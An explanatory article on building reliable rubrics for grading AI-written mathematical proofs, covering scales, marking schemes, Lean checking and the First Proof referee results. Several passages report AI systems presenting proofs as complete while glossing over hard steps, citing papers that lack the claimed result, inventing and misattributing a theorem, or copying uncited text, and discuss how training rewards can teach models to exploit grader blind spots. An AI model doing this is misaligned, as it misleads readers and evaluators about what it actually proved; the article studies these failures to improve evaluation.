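# Designing reliable rubrics for scoring AI mathematical proofs

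## What a proof rubric does and what makes it reliable

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows why a statement must be true, starting from facts the reader already accepts. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language mixed with symbols and leave out steps they expect the reader to supply. A *proof rubric* is a written rule for turning such an argument into a score. Competitions have long needed rubrics, and AI researchers now need them too, because language models produce proofs in bulk and having experts read them is slow and expensive.

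A *grader* is a person who scores proofs, and a *model grader* is a language model that scores them. A *marking scheme* is a rubric for one problem. Each *item* in it awards points for a stated piece of progress or deducts points for a stated fault. Graders often compare a proof with a *reference solution*, which is a correct proof but not necessarily the only acceptable one.

The most familiar scale comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world championship for school students, which has six problems worth 7 points each. According to the IMO's *What is IMO?*, marks reflect correctness, completeness and clarity. Partial progress can earn some points, but a 7 requires a complete and correct argument. Many researchers who grade AI proofs use the same scale.

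*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad problem, which asks solvers to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. A solver earns one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for a counting argument, two for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients are both zero, and two for proving that this cannot happen when all the roots are real and distinct. A solver whose proof of that last part is flawed can score at most 5, and solvers lose a point for "minor gaps". Two graders using this scheme will add up the points in the same way, though they may still disagree about which gaps are minor.

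### Why a right answer is not enough

A solver looking for the smallest value of x + 1/x when x is positive might try x = 1/2, 1 and 2, get 2.5, 2 and 2.5, and answer 2. The answer is right, but the solver hasn't proved it, because a proof has to cover every positive x. One proof uses the fact that x + 1/x − 2 equals (x − 1)²/x, which is never negative for positive x and is zero at x = 1.

Language models in 2025 often gave right answers with bad proofs. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had former olympiad contestants check the proofs behind correct final answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy on the answers alone. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 almost 30%, so a ranking by answers would have hidden most of the difference between them. The drop was steeper on a set of inequality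 problems. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok 3 mini scored 71.5% on final answers but only 6.0% when every step also had to be correct.

Those models are now old. Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, writes that there is a solid argument that AI would score 7 on most or all IMO problems. On research problems, though, AI still produces proofs that look better than they are. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems with no published solutions. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert referees reviewed 39 AI solutions to ten problems and passed at least one solution for seven of them. The referees repeatedly complained that the AI solutions treated the routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some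 solutions appealed to "standard arguments" at the crucial point, or cited papers that do not contain the claimed result.

The referees could have learned very little from the answers alone. One problem was to determine whether a certain space is contractible, and a random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Others were to prove a stated result, so there was no separate answer to check.

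### Why competent readers disagree

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two experts who independently scored the same olympiad solutions on a 0–7 scale gave identical marks 58% of the time, even though they had marking schemes. The problem about x + 1/x shows one way graders can disagree. Suppose a solver uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to show that x + 1/x is at least 2, then concludes that the smallest value is 2. The inequality is correct, but the solver never mentions that some x actually reaches 2. A lower bound alone doesn't prove this, since x + 1/x is also at least 1, which is not its smallest value. One grader gives 7 because it is easy to see that x = 1 works, while another gives 6 because half of the claim has no proof.

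The graders disagree about what a writer may leave to the reader, which depends on who the reader is, and neither has misread anything. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) makes the same point about level of detail. An expert can fill in the steps that a short solution omits, but the same solution may be no help to a student.

Graders also disagree because they make mistakes. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) lists mistakes among the reasons mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid, along with differences in competence and standards that change from one century to the next. *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing* (2024) adds ambiguous language as a cause. Dekoninck and colleagues traced most disagreements in the double-graded part of their collection to an error that one judge had overlooked, and concluded that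 clearer instructions could not have resolved those cases.

That finding shows the limits of what a rubric can do. Better wording would settle the dispute about x = 1, but it would do little to help a tired grader notice a wrong sign on the third page. A second reader would help more with that. Some judgements are also less reliable than others. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level proof problems, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether a solution contained incorrect logic.

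When the wording is the problem, one remedy is to replace an adjective with a question. First Proof's referees rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected, and some asked where the boundaries lay. The editors replied that, for a solution with an error or a gap, referees should ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the problem without checking the correction. If so, the revisions are minor. Referees can still disagree about the answer, but this gives them a shared test to apply.

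### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a score would be across graders, occasions and samples of problems. *Validity* is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A rubric can be reliable without being valid. If a rubric awarded one point per page, up to seven, graders would agree and the scores would be almost perfectly reliable. But the scores would be useless as a measure of correctness, because a muddled seven-page attempt would score higher than a correct one-page proof.

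A score for a single proof cannot be valid if it depends mostly on who graded it rather than on the proof itself.

A grader can give consistent scores that are wrong. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a model grader compared AI proofs with a human proof that covered more than the statement required, and it marked the omission of the extra case as an error. Two experts reviewed all 29 errors the grader had flagged and found that three came from this mismatch and that the AI proofs involved were correct. Repeating the comparison with the same reference proof could easily repeat the mistake, and the scores would look consistent.

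Graders can also be consistently lenient. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes model graders that identify a fatal error in a university-level proof and still award generous partial credit. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave 0.9 out of 1 to a proof that lacked a connectivity assumption it needed. If several model graders are lenient in the same way, they will agree closely with one another and all be wrong. The same objection applies to human referees. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, cites Löwe's argument that measures of agreement between referees cannot show whether the referees judge correctness reliably.

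Keeping only the proofs on which referees agree makes a test's labels more trustworthy, but model graders are then not tested on the proofs that divided the experts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for model graders this way from First Proof's second batch. It first dropped one system whose proofs contained many errors, then kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed.

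Validity also depends on which quality the score is meant to measure. Three AI systems solved a First Proof problem in geometry by adapting an earlier paper by the problem-setter, and several of the solutions copied its phrasing, in places line by line, without citing it. The editors had told referees to rate a correct and comprehensible solution no lower than minor revisions, however bad its citations. That rule is sound for scoring correctness but would be a bad way to decide whether a journal should publish the work. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a human author would have faced a charge of plagiarism. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that First Proof's referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately for the third batch, in October 2026.

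### Three uses of a score

People use proof scores to compare models, to choose among several proofs of one problem, and to reward a model during training. A scoring error that is harmless in one use can cause serious problems in another.

*Severity* is a grader's steady tendency to mark too low. If the same grader marks every model's proofs one point too low, the order of the models' average scores will hardly change. But if the published result is the number of proofs that earned a full 7, that number falls to zero for every model. Random errors matter less in a comparison over hundreds of proofs, where they largely cancel, than in one over ten. The dangerous errors are those that affect some models more than others. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs, which is a reason not to use a model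 being tested as the grader.

Choosing among several proofs, or *best-of-n selection*, means generating n proofs of one problem and keeping the one with the highest score. Severe grading does no harm here, because only the order of the scores matters. A single bad proof with an inflated score does, because the procedure will pick it, and the chance of having such a proof grows with n. A coarse scale also makes selection worse, because it leaves ties that can only be broken at random. Ma and colleagues tested best-of-n selection with 16 proofs per problem. A model grader that only sorted proofs into correct and incorrect picked proofs worth 2.48 points out of 7 on average. Their own model grader, which used the 0–7 scale with reference solutions and marking schemes, reached 4.14, and selection by the experts' scores reached 4.62.

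Grading errors do the most harm when a rubric is used for training, so a rubric that works well for a yearly comparison of models may be unfit for training one. In training, the score becomes the *reward*, the number that the training algorithm is designed to increase by changing the model. Random errors mostly slow this process down. A fault that the grader regularly misses is far worse, because proofs with that fault keep getting points and the model learns to write more of them. This is a reason for caution with partial credit when the score is a reward. For example, the grading prompt in *QED-Nano* (2026), a project that trained a small model to write proofs, gives credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof adequately justifies it.

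### What computer checking settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every inference. Once the kernel accepts a proof, nobody needs to grade whether the formal statement follows from the axioms. This check is stricter than a reader's. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written a long paper on a famous problem about magic squares. On a reviewer's advice, Fukui translated the argument into Lean and discovered that it relied on a claim the paper had never proved.

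The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof, written as 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI model Claude. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the result.

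That certificate depends partly on human reading, because the kernel can confirm that a formal statement has a proof but not that the statement means what its author intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and the communities checked that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The same post examines a large release of AI-written mathematics by OpenAI. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the main theorem of the paper.

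A machine-checked proof may also be one that nobody can follow. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge published no readable paper with the code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the machine checks independently and found no errors, then began a guide for human readers. The guide's second version, dated 22 November, ran to 265 pages and still reduced the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The proof is still correct, but checking it with the kernel does not help score its clarity or what it teaches.

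Many proofs are never checked by a kernel. OpenAI's release contained 722 papers, and according to Xena fewer than half came with any Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without code because of a sign error. A kernel also gives no partial credit, so a proof with one missing step fails whether that step is trivial or central to the problem. Scoring the rest of such a proof requires a grader and a rubric.

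## Choosing what to score and on what scale

The simplest scale has two values, correct and incorrect. It suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether another mathematician may build on a theorem, and it is the only scale that a proof checker such as Lean can apply. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems from a catalogue named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A problem counted as solved only if the system proved or disproved the conjecture in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Some of those four may have come much closer than others, but a two-value scale doesn't record the difference.

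The 0–7 scale lets graders distinguish between failed attempts. Ma and colleagues chose it for ProofBench, their collection of graded AI proofs, partly because it matches the marking in most leading competitions. The Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, marks out of 10, so they had to convert its eleven possible marks to eight. The middle of the scale needs a marking scheme, because a 3 means little until someone has written down which steps earn three points. Extra levels are also useless if graders can't tell them apart. When more than one expert scored a ProofBench proof, their scores fell within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. If one grader gives a proof 5 and another grader gives a different proof 6, that is therefore weak evidence that the first proof is worse.

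A six-tier scale for university-level proofs has the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. The steps get smaller near the top, so a proof loses 0.1 for a slip that any reader could correct, compared with one point, or 0.14, on a seven-point scale. This suits averages over many proofs, where small slips should have little effect. However, graders may give 0.9 to proofs they mean to fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0.9 to a broken QEDBENCH proof, which therefore kept nearly all its credit.

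Journal editors use verdicts instead of points, and Abouzaid and colleagues defined four verdicts for First Proof's second batch. A solution is essentially flawless if the only disagreements are about style. It needs minor revisions if it has a few easily corrected errors, and major revisions if the strategy is sound but a flaw in carrying it out would take significant work to fix. Referees should reject a solution whose strategy is not clearly salvageable.

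These verdicts measure how much work a repair would take, so graders can apply them without a marking scheme or an expected route, which suits research problems. For example, one AI system answered a question about a stochastic differential equation with a different method from the problem-setters', and all three referees rated its proof essentially flawless. A marking scheme based on the human proof would have had few items that applied to the AI's proof.

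A model grader can use the same idea on a finer scale. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written scientific text, includes a scoring prompt that instructs the model to assume the proof has a problem and rate how much work it would take to correct it. Scores from 1 to 4 are normal for a competent proof, while 7 or 8 means that the proof does not establish its claim and nobody can see how to fix it. In a test, a flawed proof scored higher than a sound one with probability 0.81, where guessing would give 0.5. The scores are therefore good enough to decide which proofs a human should read first, but not to conclude that a particular proof is wrong.

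### Picking the best of several proofs

The number of levels matters most when a grader has to choose among proofs of the same problem. In a best-of-n experiment, Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, then had graders, also running on o3, select one proof per problem. The proofs selected by the binary grader averaged 2.48 points, and those selected by the best 0–7 grader averaged 4.14. Always selecting the best proof would have averaged 4.62, so the 0–7 grader closed 78% of the gap between the binary grader and perfect selection.

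Suppose a binary grader passes four of the sixteen proofs, and experts would score those four 7, 6, 5 and 2. The four are tied, so the grader has to pick one at random, and the expert score of its pick is 5 on average. A 0–7 grader that agreed with the experts would pick the 7. On a hard problem the binary grader may fail all sixteen, and then it is as likely to pick a proof worth 0 as one worth 4.

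The scale may not account for all of the gain. The grader that reached 4.14 also had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and its score was the median of five runs. A 0–7 grader with neither document chose significantly worse proofs than the graders that had a marking scheme. Ma and colleagues also tried having the model compare proofs in pairs, which requires no scale. Neither a full tournament among 16 proofs (120 comparisons) nor a knockout (15 comparisons) matched the 0–7 grader.

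The experiment also counts picking a proof that scores 4 as better than picking one that scores 0. That is right for a student looking for ideas or a system that will repair the proof. Someone who needs a finished proof can use neither, and would care only about how often the grader picked a proof that scores 7.

### When a yes or no is better

Adding up partial credit can rank a system with no complete proofs above one with several. Suppose one system completely proves three of six olympiad problems, each worth 7 points, and scores 0 on the others, while another earns 4 points on all six. The second system scores higher, 24 to 21. If the claim is that a system can prove theorems, the number of complete proofs is the better measure.

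A strict yes-or-no rule is also useful for deciding when to stop searching. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes an olympiad system built on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of models. In single-model runs, the system starts with 128 attempts at a problem and checks each distinct proof 64 times. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 of those checks remain and all of them score it 1.

Requiring a proof to pass all 60 checks is strict. If each check has a 90% chance of missing a certain fault, and the checks err independently, the chance that all 60 miss it is 0.9 to the power 60, or about 0.2%. The rule also rejects correct proofs. A correct proof that passes a single check 99% of the time passes all 60 only 55% of the time. The system can tolerate this loss because it has many attempts and up to eight rounds in which to improve them. But checks by one model are not independent, and a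 fault that the model never detects will pass any number of them.

For the final assessment, the same project switches to a 0–7 scale. A jury of models scores the selected proof, and the problem counts as solved only if the proof gets full credit. Other projects can copy this arrangement, because 0–7 scores record differences among failed proofs that a yes/no grade loses, and evaluators can still count the 7s afterwards.

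Before using a binary score, test organizers have to decide how complete an answer must be to pass. One problem in First Proof's second batch asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. The problem-setters had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect it may hold up to 1/3. One AI solution did not find their argument but proved the inequality for two infinite families of values, one of them apparently new. It also gave counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the solution passed even though it was incomplete.

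The choice can change a published total. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported ten passes for its own system on the same ten problems. Nine were complete solutions, accepted by the system's own model verifier, and the tenth was a partial answer to the question about p. The total would have been nine under a rule that required complete answers.

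### First Proof's two designs

First Proof changed its grading scale between its second and third batches. For each batch, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help, and about thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

In the second batch, in June 2026, two or three referees read each solution, which was labeled with a random animal name. They were to give correctness the most weight, but also to comment on novelty, exposition and citations. After reading their reports, an editorial board rated 5 of the 39 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19.

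A solution passed if it was flawless or needed only minor revisions, so choosing between major revisions and rejection did not affect a system's total. Few solutions were judged to need major revisions, and that category was unclear from the start. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, a blog post about the plans for the batch, Gilbert lists the four verdicts and admits to having forgotten what belongs under major revisions. The referees of one solution debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, because they thought the missing claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

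The board also sometimes gave the same verdict to very different work. For example, it rejected two attempts at a problem in metric geometry. In one, the system made real progress beyond the published literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. In the other, the system invented a theorem that matched the problem, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem-setter and deduced the answer from it.

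"Minor revisions" had a similar problem, because referees used it both for mathematical errors and for missing citations. Abouzaid and colleagues marked in their results table which of the two each referee had found. In Jiang and colleagues' copy of that table, 17 of the 28 recommendations for minor revisions concern only citations, not the mathematics.

For the third batch, in October 2026, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists no score for novelty. The organisers also introduced negative scores to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one, according to First Proof's announcement of the results (2026). Jiang and colleagues report that the correctness score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a problem the system declines, and that a solution counts as correct at 0.5 or above.

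Several entrants were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and check its work. The table shows how many of the ten problems each entrant solved.

| Entrant | June 2026: passes | October 2026: correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 6, with one solution missing | 9 |
| OpenAI's model on its own | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| UCLA's harness | 5 | – |
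| Momus, a Princeton harness | 1 | – |
| MerLean, an academic harness | – | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic, using Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 3, with five problems declined |
| Humanize, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | – | 0 |

The two columns come from different tests, since the October problems were new and their human proofs could run to 12 pages instead of 8. ProofCouncil's June score is also uncertain. The October announcement credits it with two more correct answers than in June, which would make seven in June, but the June report records six passes. ProofCouncil had produced nothing for one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that it would otherwise have earned the top verdict. A rubric needs a rule for answers lost to technical failures, particularly if wrong answers lose points. If a missing answer then scores 0, a system whose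 connection fails does better than one that submits a bad proof.

### Penalising wrong answers

A wrong proof takes up readers' time, unlike a blank page. First Proof began in February 2026 as an informal experiment without official grading, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check. But a scale that starts at 0 gives a system no reason to withhold a doubtful proof, because the worst score is the same as the score for not answering.

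Suppose a correct proof earns a points, a wrong one loses b points, and no answer scores 0. If the chance that a proof is correct is p, submitting it earns a with probability p and loses b with probability 1 − p. The expected score is

pa − (1 − p)b.

Submitting pays when this is above zero, which means that pa is greater than b − pb. Moving both terms with p to the same side gives p(a + b) > b, so the system should submit only if

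p > b/(a + b).

If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, a system should submit a proof only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. With no penalty, it should submit everything. The designer can also choose the threshold first and calculate the penalty from it. To make a system hold back any proof that is less than 90% likely to be correct, the designer must deduct nine times as many points for a wrong proof as a correct one earns, which would be 63 points on a 7-point scale.

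A system might have an 80% chance of solving each of four problems and a 30% chance of solving each of six others. With no penalty for wrong proofs, its expected score is 3.2 points from the first four and 1.8 from the rest, so it does best by submitting all ten. With a 1-point penalty for each wrong proof, each of the first four is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average, and each of the other six is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Submitting all ten then earns 0 points on average, while submitting only the first four earns 2.4.

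The same calculation can be applied to the October results, on the simplifying assumption that every correct solution scored 1 and every other submission scored −1. Siege submitted solutions to five of the ten problems and got three right, for a total of 1. Submitting the other five would have raised its total only if at least three of them had been correct. GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and got seven right, for a total of 4, so a system can do well under a penalty without declining any problems.

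The penalty works only if a system can estimate its own chance of being right. If it believes that each of its proofs is 95% likely to be correct, it will submit them all under most penalties, even if many are wrong. The system's developers must also care about the expected score. The headline of First Proof's October announcement gives the number of problems solved, 9 out of 10, and a wrong answer doesn't lower that number. A developer who mainly wants a good headline should still submit everything, so organisers who penalise wrong answers should publish the total after penalties at least as prominently as the number solved.

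Grading errors weaken the penalty too, because p in the formula is the chance that graders will *mark* the proof correct. If they pass every correct proof and one wrong proof in five, a proof with a 37.5% chance of being correct has a 50% chance of passing (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5). The threshold drops from 50% to 37.5%, and a system that writes convincing wrong proofs gains the most.

Designers who give partial credit also have to decide which attempts deserve 0. If every flawed proof scores −1, the system that honestly reported progress on the metric geometry problem would have done better to submit nothing, and readers would have lost its ideas. If any partial progress earns a positive score, a system can avoid the penalty for a wrong proof by adding easy lemmas. A workable rule is to penalise false claims instead of incomplete proofs. A system that states where its proof stops then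 scores 0 or a little more, and one that claims a complete proof using an invented theorem gets the full penalty.

### Whether exposition belongs in the total

One argument for a single total that includes exposition is that readers get little from a proof they can't follow, and poor writing also makes correctness harder to judge. One reviewer in June thought an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite a solution about von Neumann algebras, even though its approach was correct. Best-of-n selection also needs a single ranking. If the organisers don't supply a single grade, other people will make one, as in Scientific American's article on the June results, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

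When a rubric adds scores for correctness and exposition into one total, good writing can make up for bad mathematics. One solution from June, to a topology problem, was correct but far too long, and a reviewer judged it the worst written of the four. Another from June, to a matroid problem, was mostly lucid but had a vague paragraph in place of the most important step. Under a rubric with 6 points for correctness and 4 for exposition, the topology solution might get 6 + 0 = 6. The matroid solution would get 3 + 4 = 7 if a grader gave it half marks for the mathematics around the missing step. In fact, the referees, who put correctness first, passed the topology solution, and the board rejected the matroid solution.

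A total score also doesn't show which qualities have improved. In October, running GPT-6 Astra on its own on the ten problems cost $36, while running ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as a base model, cost $1,888. ProofCouncil gave two more correct answers than Astra, and First Proof reports that seven of its solutions had adequate citations, compared with four of Astra's. However, a third of ProofCouncil's responses had a negative average score for exposition. That matters to someone choosing a system to write lecture notes, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

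Judgements of writing also vary more with taste. The referees of the topology problem were split between two solutions when naming the one that read most like a mathematician's work. One of these two drew a complaint that it was hard to verify because it didn't identify its method of computing homology. Adding a writing score to the total makes the total less reliable, even if graders agree about the mathematics.

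For most purposes, separate scores are better, with the other scores counting only if the proof is correct. A comparison of models can report the three scores side by side. In best-of-n selection, a grader can rank proofs by correctness first and use exposition only to break ties, so that a well-written wrong proof never ranks above a correct one. An olympiad can keep its single mark because its marking schemes already tie almost every point to a mathematical step.

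Even with separate scores for mathematics and writing, it is not always obvious which score a fault should lower. The badly written topology solution used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement, and on that reading the mathematics was correct, so the omission counted against the writing. If the term had had no sensible reading, the omission would have been a gap in the proof. A rubric has to specify which score an undefined term or a skipped step should lower, or some graders will deduct for it twice and others not at all.

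## Drafting the marking scheme for a problem

On a 0–7 scale, the person who drafts the marking scheme makes most of the decisions about partial credit before anyone reads a proof. Olympiad markers have a settled procedure for drafting one. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) describes it for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), where each problem is worth 7 points. Every problem has a captain, who writes its marking scheme and leads its graders. After the weekend contest, the captain drafts the scheme between Monday and Wednesday, tries it on a few scripts (the students' written solutions) by Friday, and only then tells the graders to start entering scores.

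### A problem about counting divisors

Problem 2 of USEMO (2021) is to find all positive integers n such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n positive divisors. For example, 4 works because 2⁴ − 1 = 15 has four divisors (1, 3, 5 and 15), but 5 fails because 2⁵ − 1 = 31 has only two. The answer is 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32, and the hard part is proving that there are no others.

One solution writes n as a power of 2 times an odd number m. If n = 4m, for example, then

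2ⁿ − 1 = (2ᵐ − 1)(2ᵐ + 1)(2²ᵐ + 1).

No two of these factors share a divisor greater than 1, so the solver can multiply their divisor counts to get the number of divisors of 2ⁿ − 1. Only perfect squares have an odd number of divisors. If none of the three factors were a square, all three counts would be even, and their product would be a multiple of 8. But the product is supposed to be 4m, which is not a multiple of 8 when m is odd, so one of the factors is a square. The argument works for any power of 2, because there is always one more factor than there are 2s in the prime factorization of n.

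The only possible squares are 2¹ − 1 = 1 and 2³ + 1 = 9, so m is 1 or 3. When n is a power of 2, the factors greater than 1 are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, which are all prime, and then 2³² + 1, which is not. So powers of 2 work only up to 32. When m is 3, only n = 6 works.

### From solutions to items

Chen tells captains to try the problem themselves before reading anything. A captain who has struggled with a problem knows where the difficulty lies, which is hard to see from a polished solution. The captain then reads the official solutions and, if possible, some by students, and lists four kinds of thing for each solution:

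- its major milestones;
- weaker versions of those milestones, and special cases that students might try;
- claims that students might guess without proving, which is common in geometry;
- errors and omissions to expect in solutions that are otherwise complete.

Each entry on the list becomes an item, even if it is worth no points. For the divisor problem, Chen's guidance includes the scheme that USEMO used, which covers two official solutions. One is the factoring argument above. The other counts primes, using Zsigmondy's theorem, which implies that for every n above 1 except 6, 2ⁿ − 1 has a prime factor that divides none of the earlier numbers 2¹ − 1, 2² − 1 and so on. So 2ⁿ − 1 has at least as many different prime factors as n has prime factors counted with repeats. If 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n divisors, it can't have more different prime factors than that, so the two counts must be equal.

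| Score | Factoring argument | Prime-counting argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Writes down the factorisation | Writes down the lower bound from Zsigmondy's theorem |
| 2 | Proves that one factor is a perfect square | Proves that the two counts are equal, or something similar |
| 3 | Proves that m is 1 or 3 | Proves that n is 6 or a power of a prime |
| 7 | Gives a complete solution | Gives a complete solution |

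With either argument, students get nothing for the correct list of values, or for proving that special cases such as odd n fail. A solution that is otherwise complete loses one point if the student

- never mentions that all the listed values work;
- claims that every power of 2 works;
- gives a list that is wrong in some other way, unless the only mistake is leaving out n = 1, which costs nothing;
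- uses the factoring argument but doesn't properly prove which of the factors can be squares.

The points for these items are not added together. An unfinished solution earns only the points for its best item, and a complete one loses only its largest deduction. For example, a student who lists all seven values and proves that no odd number above 1 works scores 0. A student who proves that one factor is a square and then gets stuck scores 2, and one who finishes the argument but wrongly includes 64 scores 6.

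The items worth 0 prevent a lot of disagreement. The proof that odd numbers above 1 fail is correct but takes only a line or two, so without a rule some graders would give it a point and others would not. Another contest might reasonably decide differently. For instance, the USA Mathematical Talent Search's *Round 2 Grading Rubric* for 2025–26 gives one point on one problem for a correct answer with little or no explanation. Either choice allows reliable grading, provided the scheme states it.

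### Using a theorem and naming it

Chen advises against items that give a point for mentioning a theorem. The student should have to apply the theorem to something in the problem and draw a conclusion. Otherwise, Chen warns, graders reward "lists of buzz words". In the divisor problem, a student who only writes down what Zsigmondy's theorem implies about the number of primes gets 0, while one who uses it to prove that the two counts are equal gets 2.

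The same scheme gives full credit for a citation that completes a step. Students who use the factoring argument have to show that 2ʳ + 1 is a square only when r = 3. They can prove this in a few lines or cite Mihăilescu's theorem, which says that 8 and 9 are the only consecutive perfect powers. The citation counts as a proof because the theorem directly implies this claim.

This rule matters even more for AI proofs than for students' work. A student who thinks of Zsigmondy's theorem during a contest has at least recognised what kind of problem it is. A language model can easily list a dozen relevant theorems for almost any problem, so a point for naming one gives the grader very little information.

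### Several routes to a proof

Chen recommends a separate scheme for each class of approach and lets the captain decide which solutions belong together. Graders score a script under every approach that applies and keep the highest score. They never add points from different approaches, because partial progress on a factoring argument and partial progress on a prime-counting argument don't combine into a proof.

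The points should also be comparable between approaches. In the divisor scheme, both arguments have a milestone worth 2 points and another worth 3, and by the later one the student has reduced the problem to a few families of n. A student who gets stuck there scores the same with either argument.

Computation is harder to divide into milestones. Many geometry problems have a short argument about angles and circles, but a solver can also place the figure in coordinates and calculate. If the calculation stops halfway, a grader can't easily tell whether it was about to succeed. USEMO's graders therefore usually credit an unfinished calculation only for the geometric facts it establishes.

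AI systems often solve problems by calculation, so a marking scheme for their proofs should treat this as a normal approach. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how their MathArena project, which tests models on mathematics, graded AI solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Many models tried to solve the two geometry problems with pages of algebra. A scheme that listed only the milestones of the geometric solution would have given graders almost no help in marking those attempts.

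### Testing the draft and setting the numbers

Once the items are drafted, the captain tries them on some randomly chosen scripts and adds any that are missing. University teachers do something similar. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) describes a project with 65 student-written solutions, some containing deliberate misconceptions. The team revised its marking scheme several times and ended with a shorter one that gave each mark level one defining strength and one limitation.

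A drafter with no scripts can make some. For the 2025 USAMO, Ospanov and colleagues took a correct solution, chose a target score at random, and inserted errors that matched the corresponding deductions in the marking scheme. They also had a language model do the same and revise its own output. When experts graded 50 of the model's faulty proofs, their scores matched the intended score 67% of the time and came within a point of it 83% of the time.

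A captain could test a marking scheme by inserting errors into proofs, a method that has been used to test model graders. If a proof is meant to be worth 4 and a colleague who doesn't know this gives it 6, either the proof or the wording of the scheme needs fixing. The captain can only insert errors they have already thought of, so this test won't reveal the ones the scheme has missed.

The exercise also showed that items can depend on one another. Problem 1 of the 2025 USAMO is about the digits of a number written in base 2n, and a mistake in setting up that representation undermines most of what follows. Ospanov and colleagues found that a proof with a gap in such a basic step typically loses points on several items. A scheme should therefore state whether a student who misses an early item can still earn the later ones. For example, USEMO's scheme for problem 3 of 2020 gives a point for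 a later step even if the student has only described two key points reasonably, without proving the description.

Chen sets the point values after the test and calls this step delicate. The captain should consult the other graders on these values, because the right number for one problem depends on the schemes for the rest. If half a solution earns 3 points on problem 1 but only 1 point on problem 4, a student's total depends on which of the two the student half-solved. According to Chen, partial credit also varies by contest, with American contests among the least generous and the IMO more generous.

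This problem particularly affects AI test sets because they often combine several contests. Ma and colleagues drew on six contests for ProofBench. If each scheme followed the marking conventions of its own contest, a model's average score would depend partly on the mix of problems.

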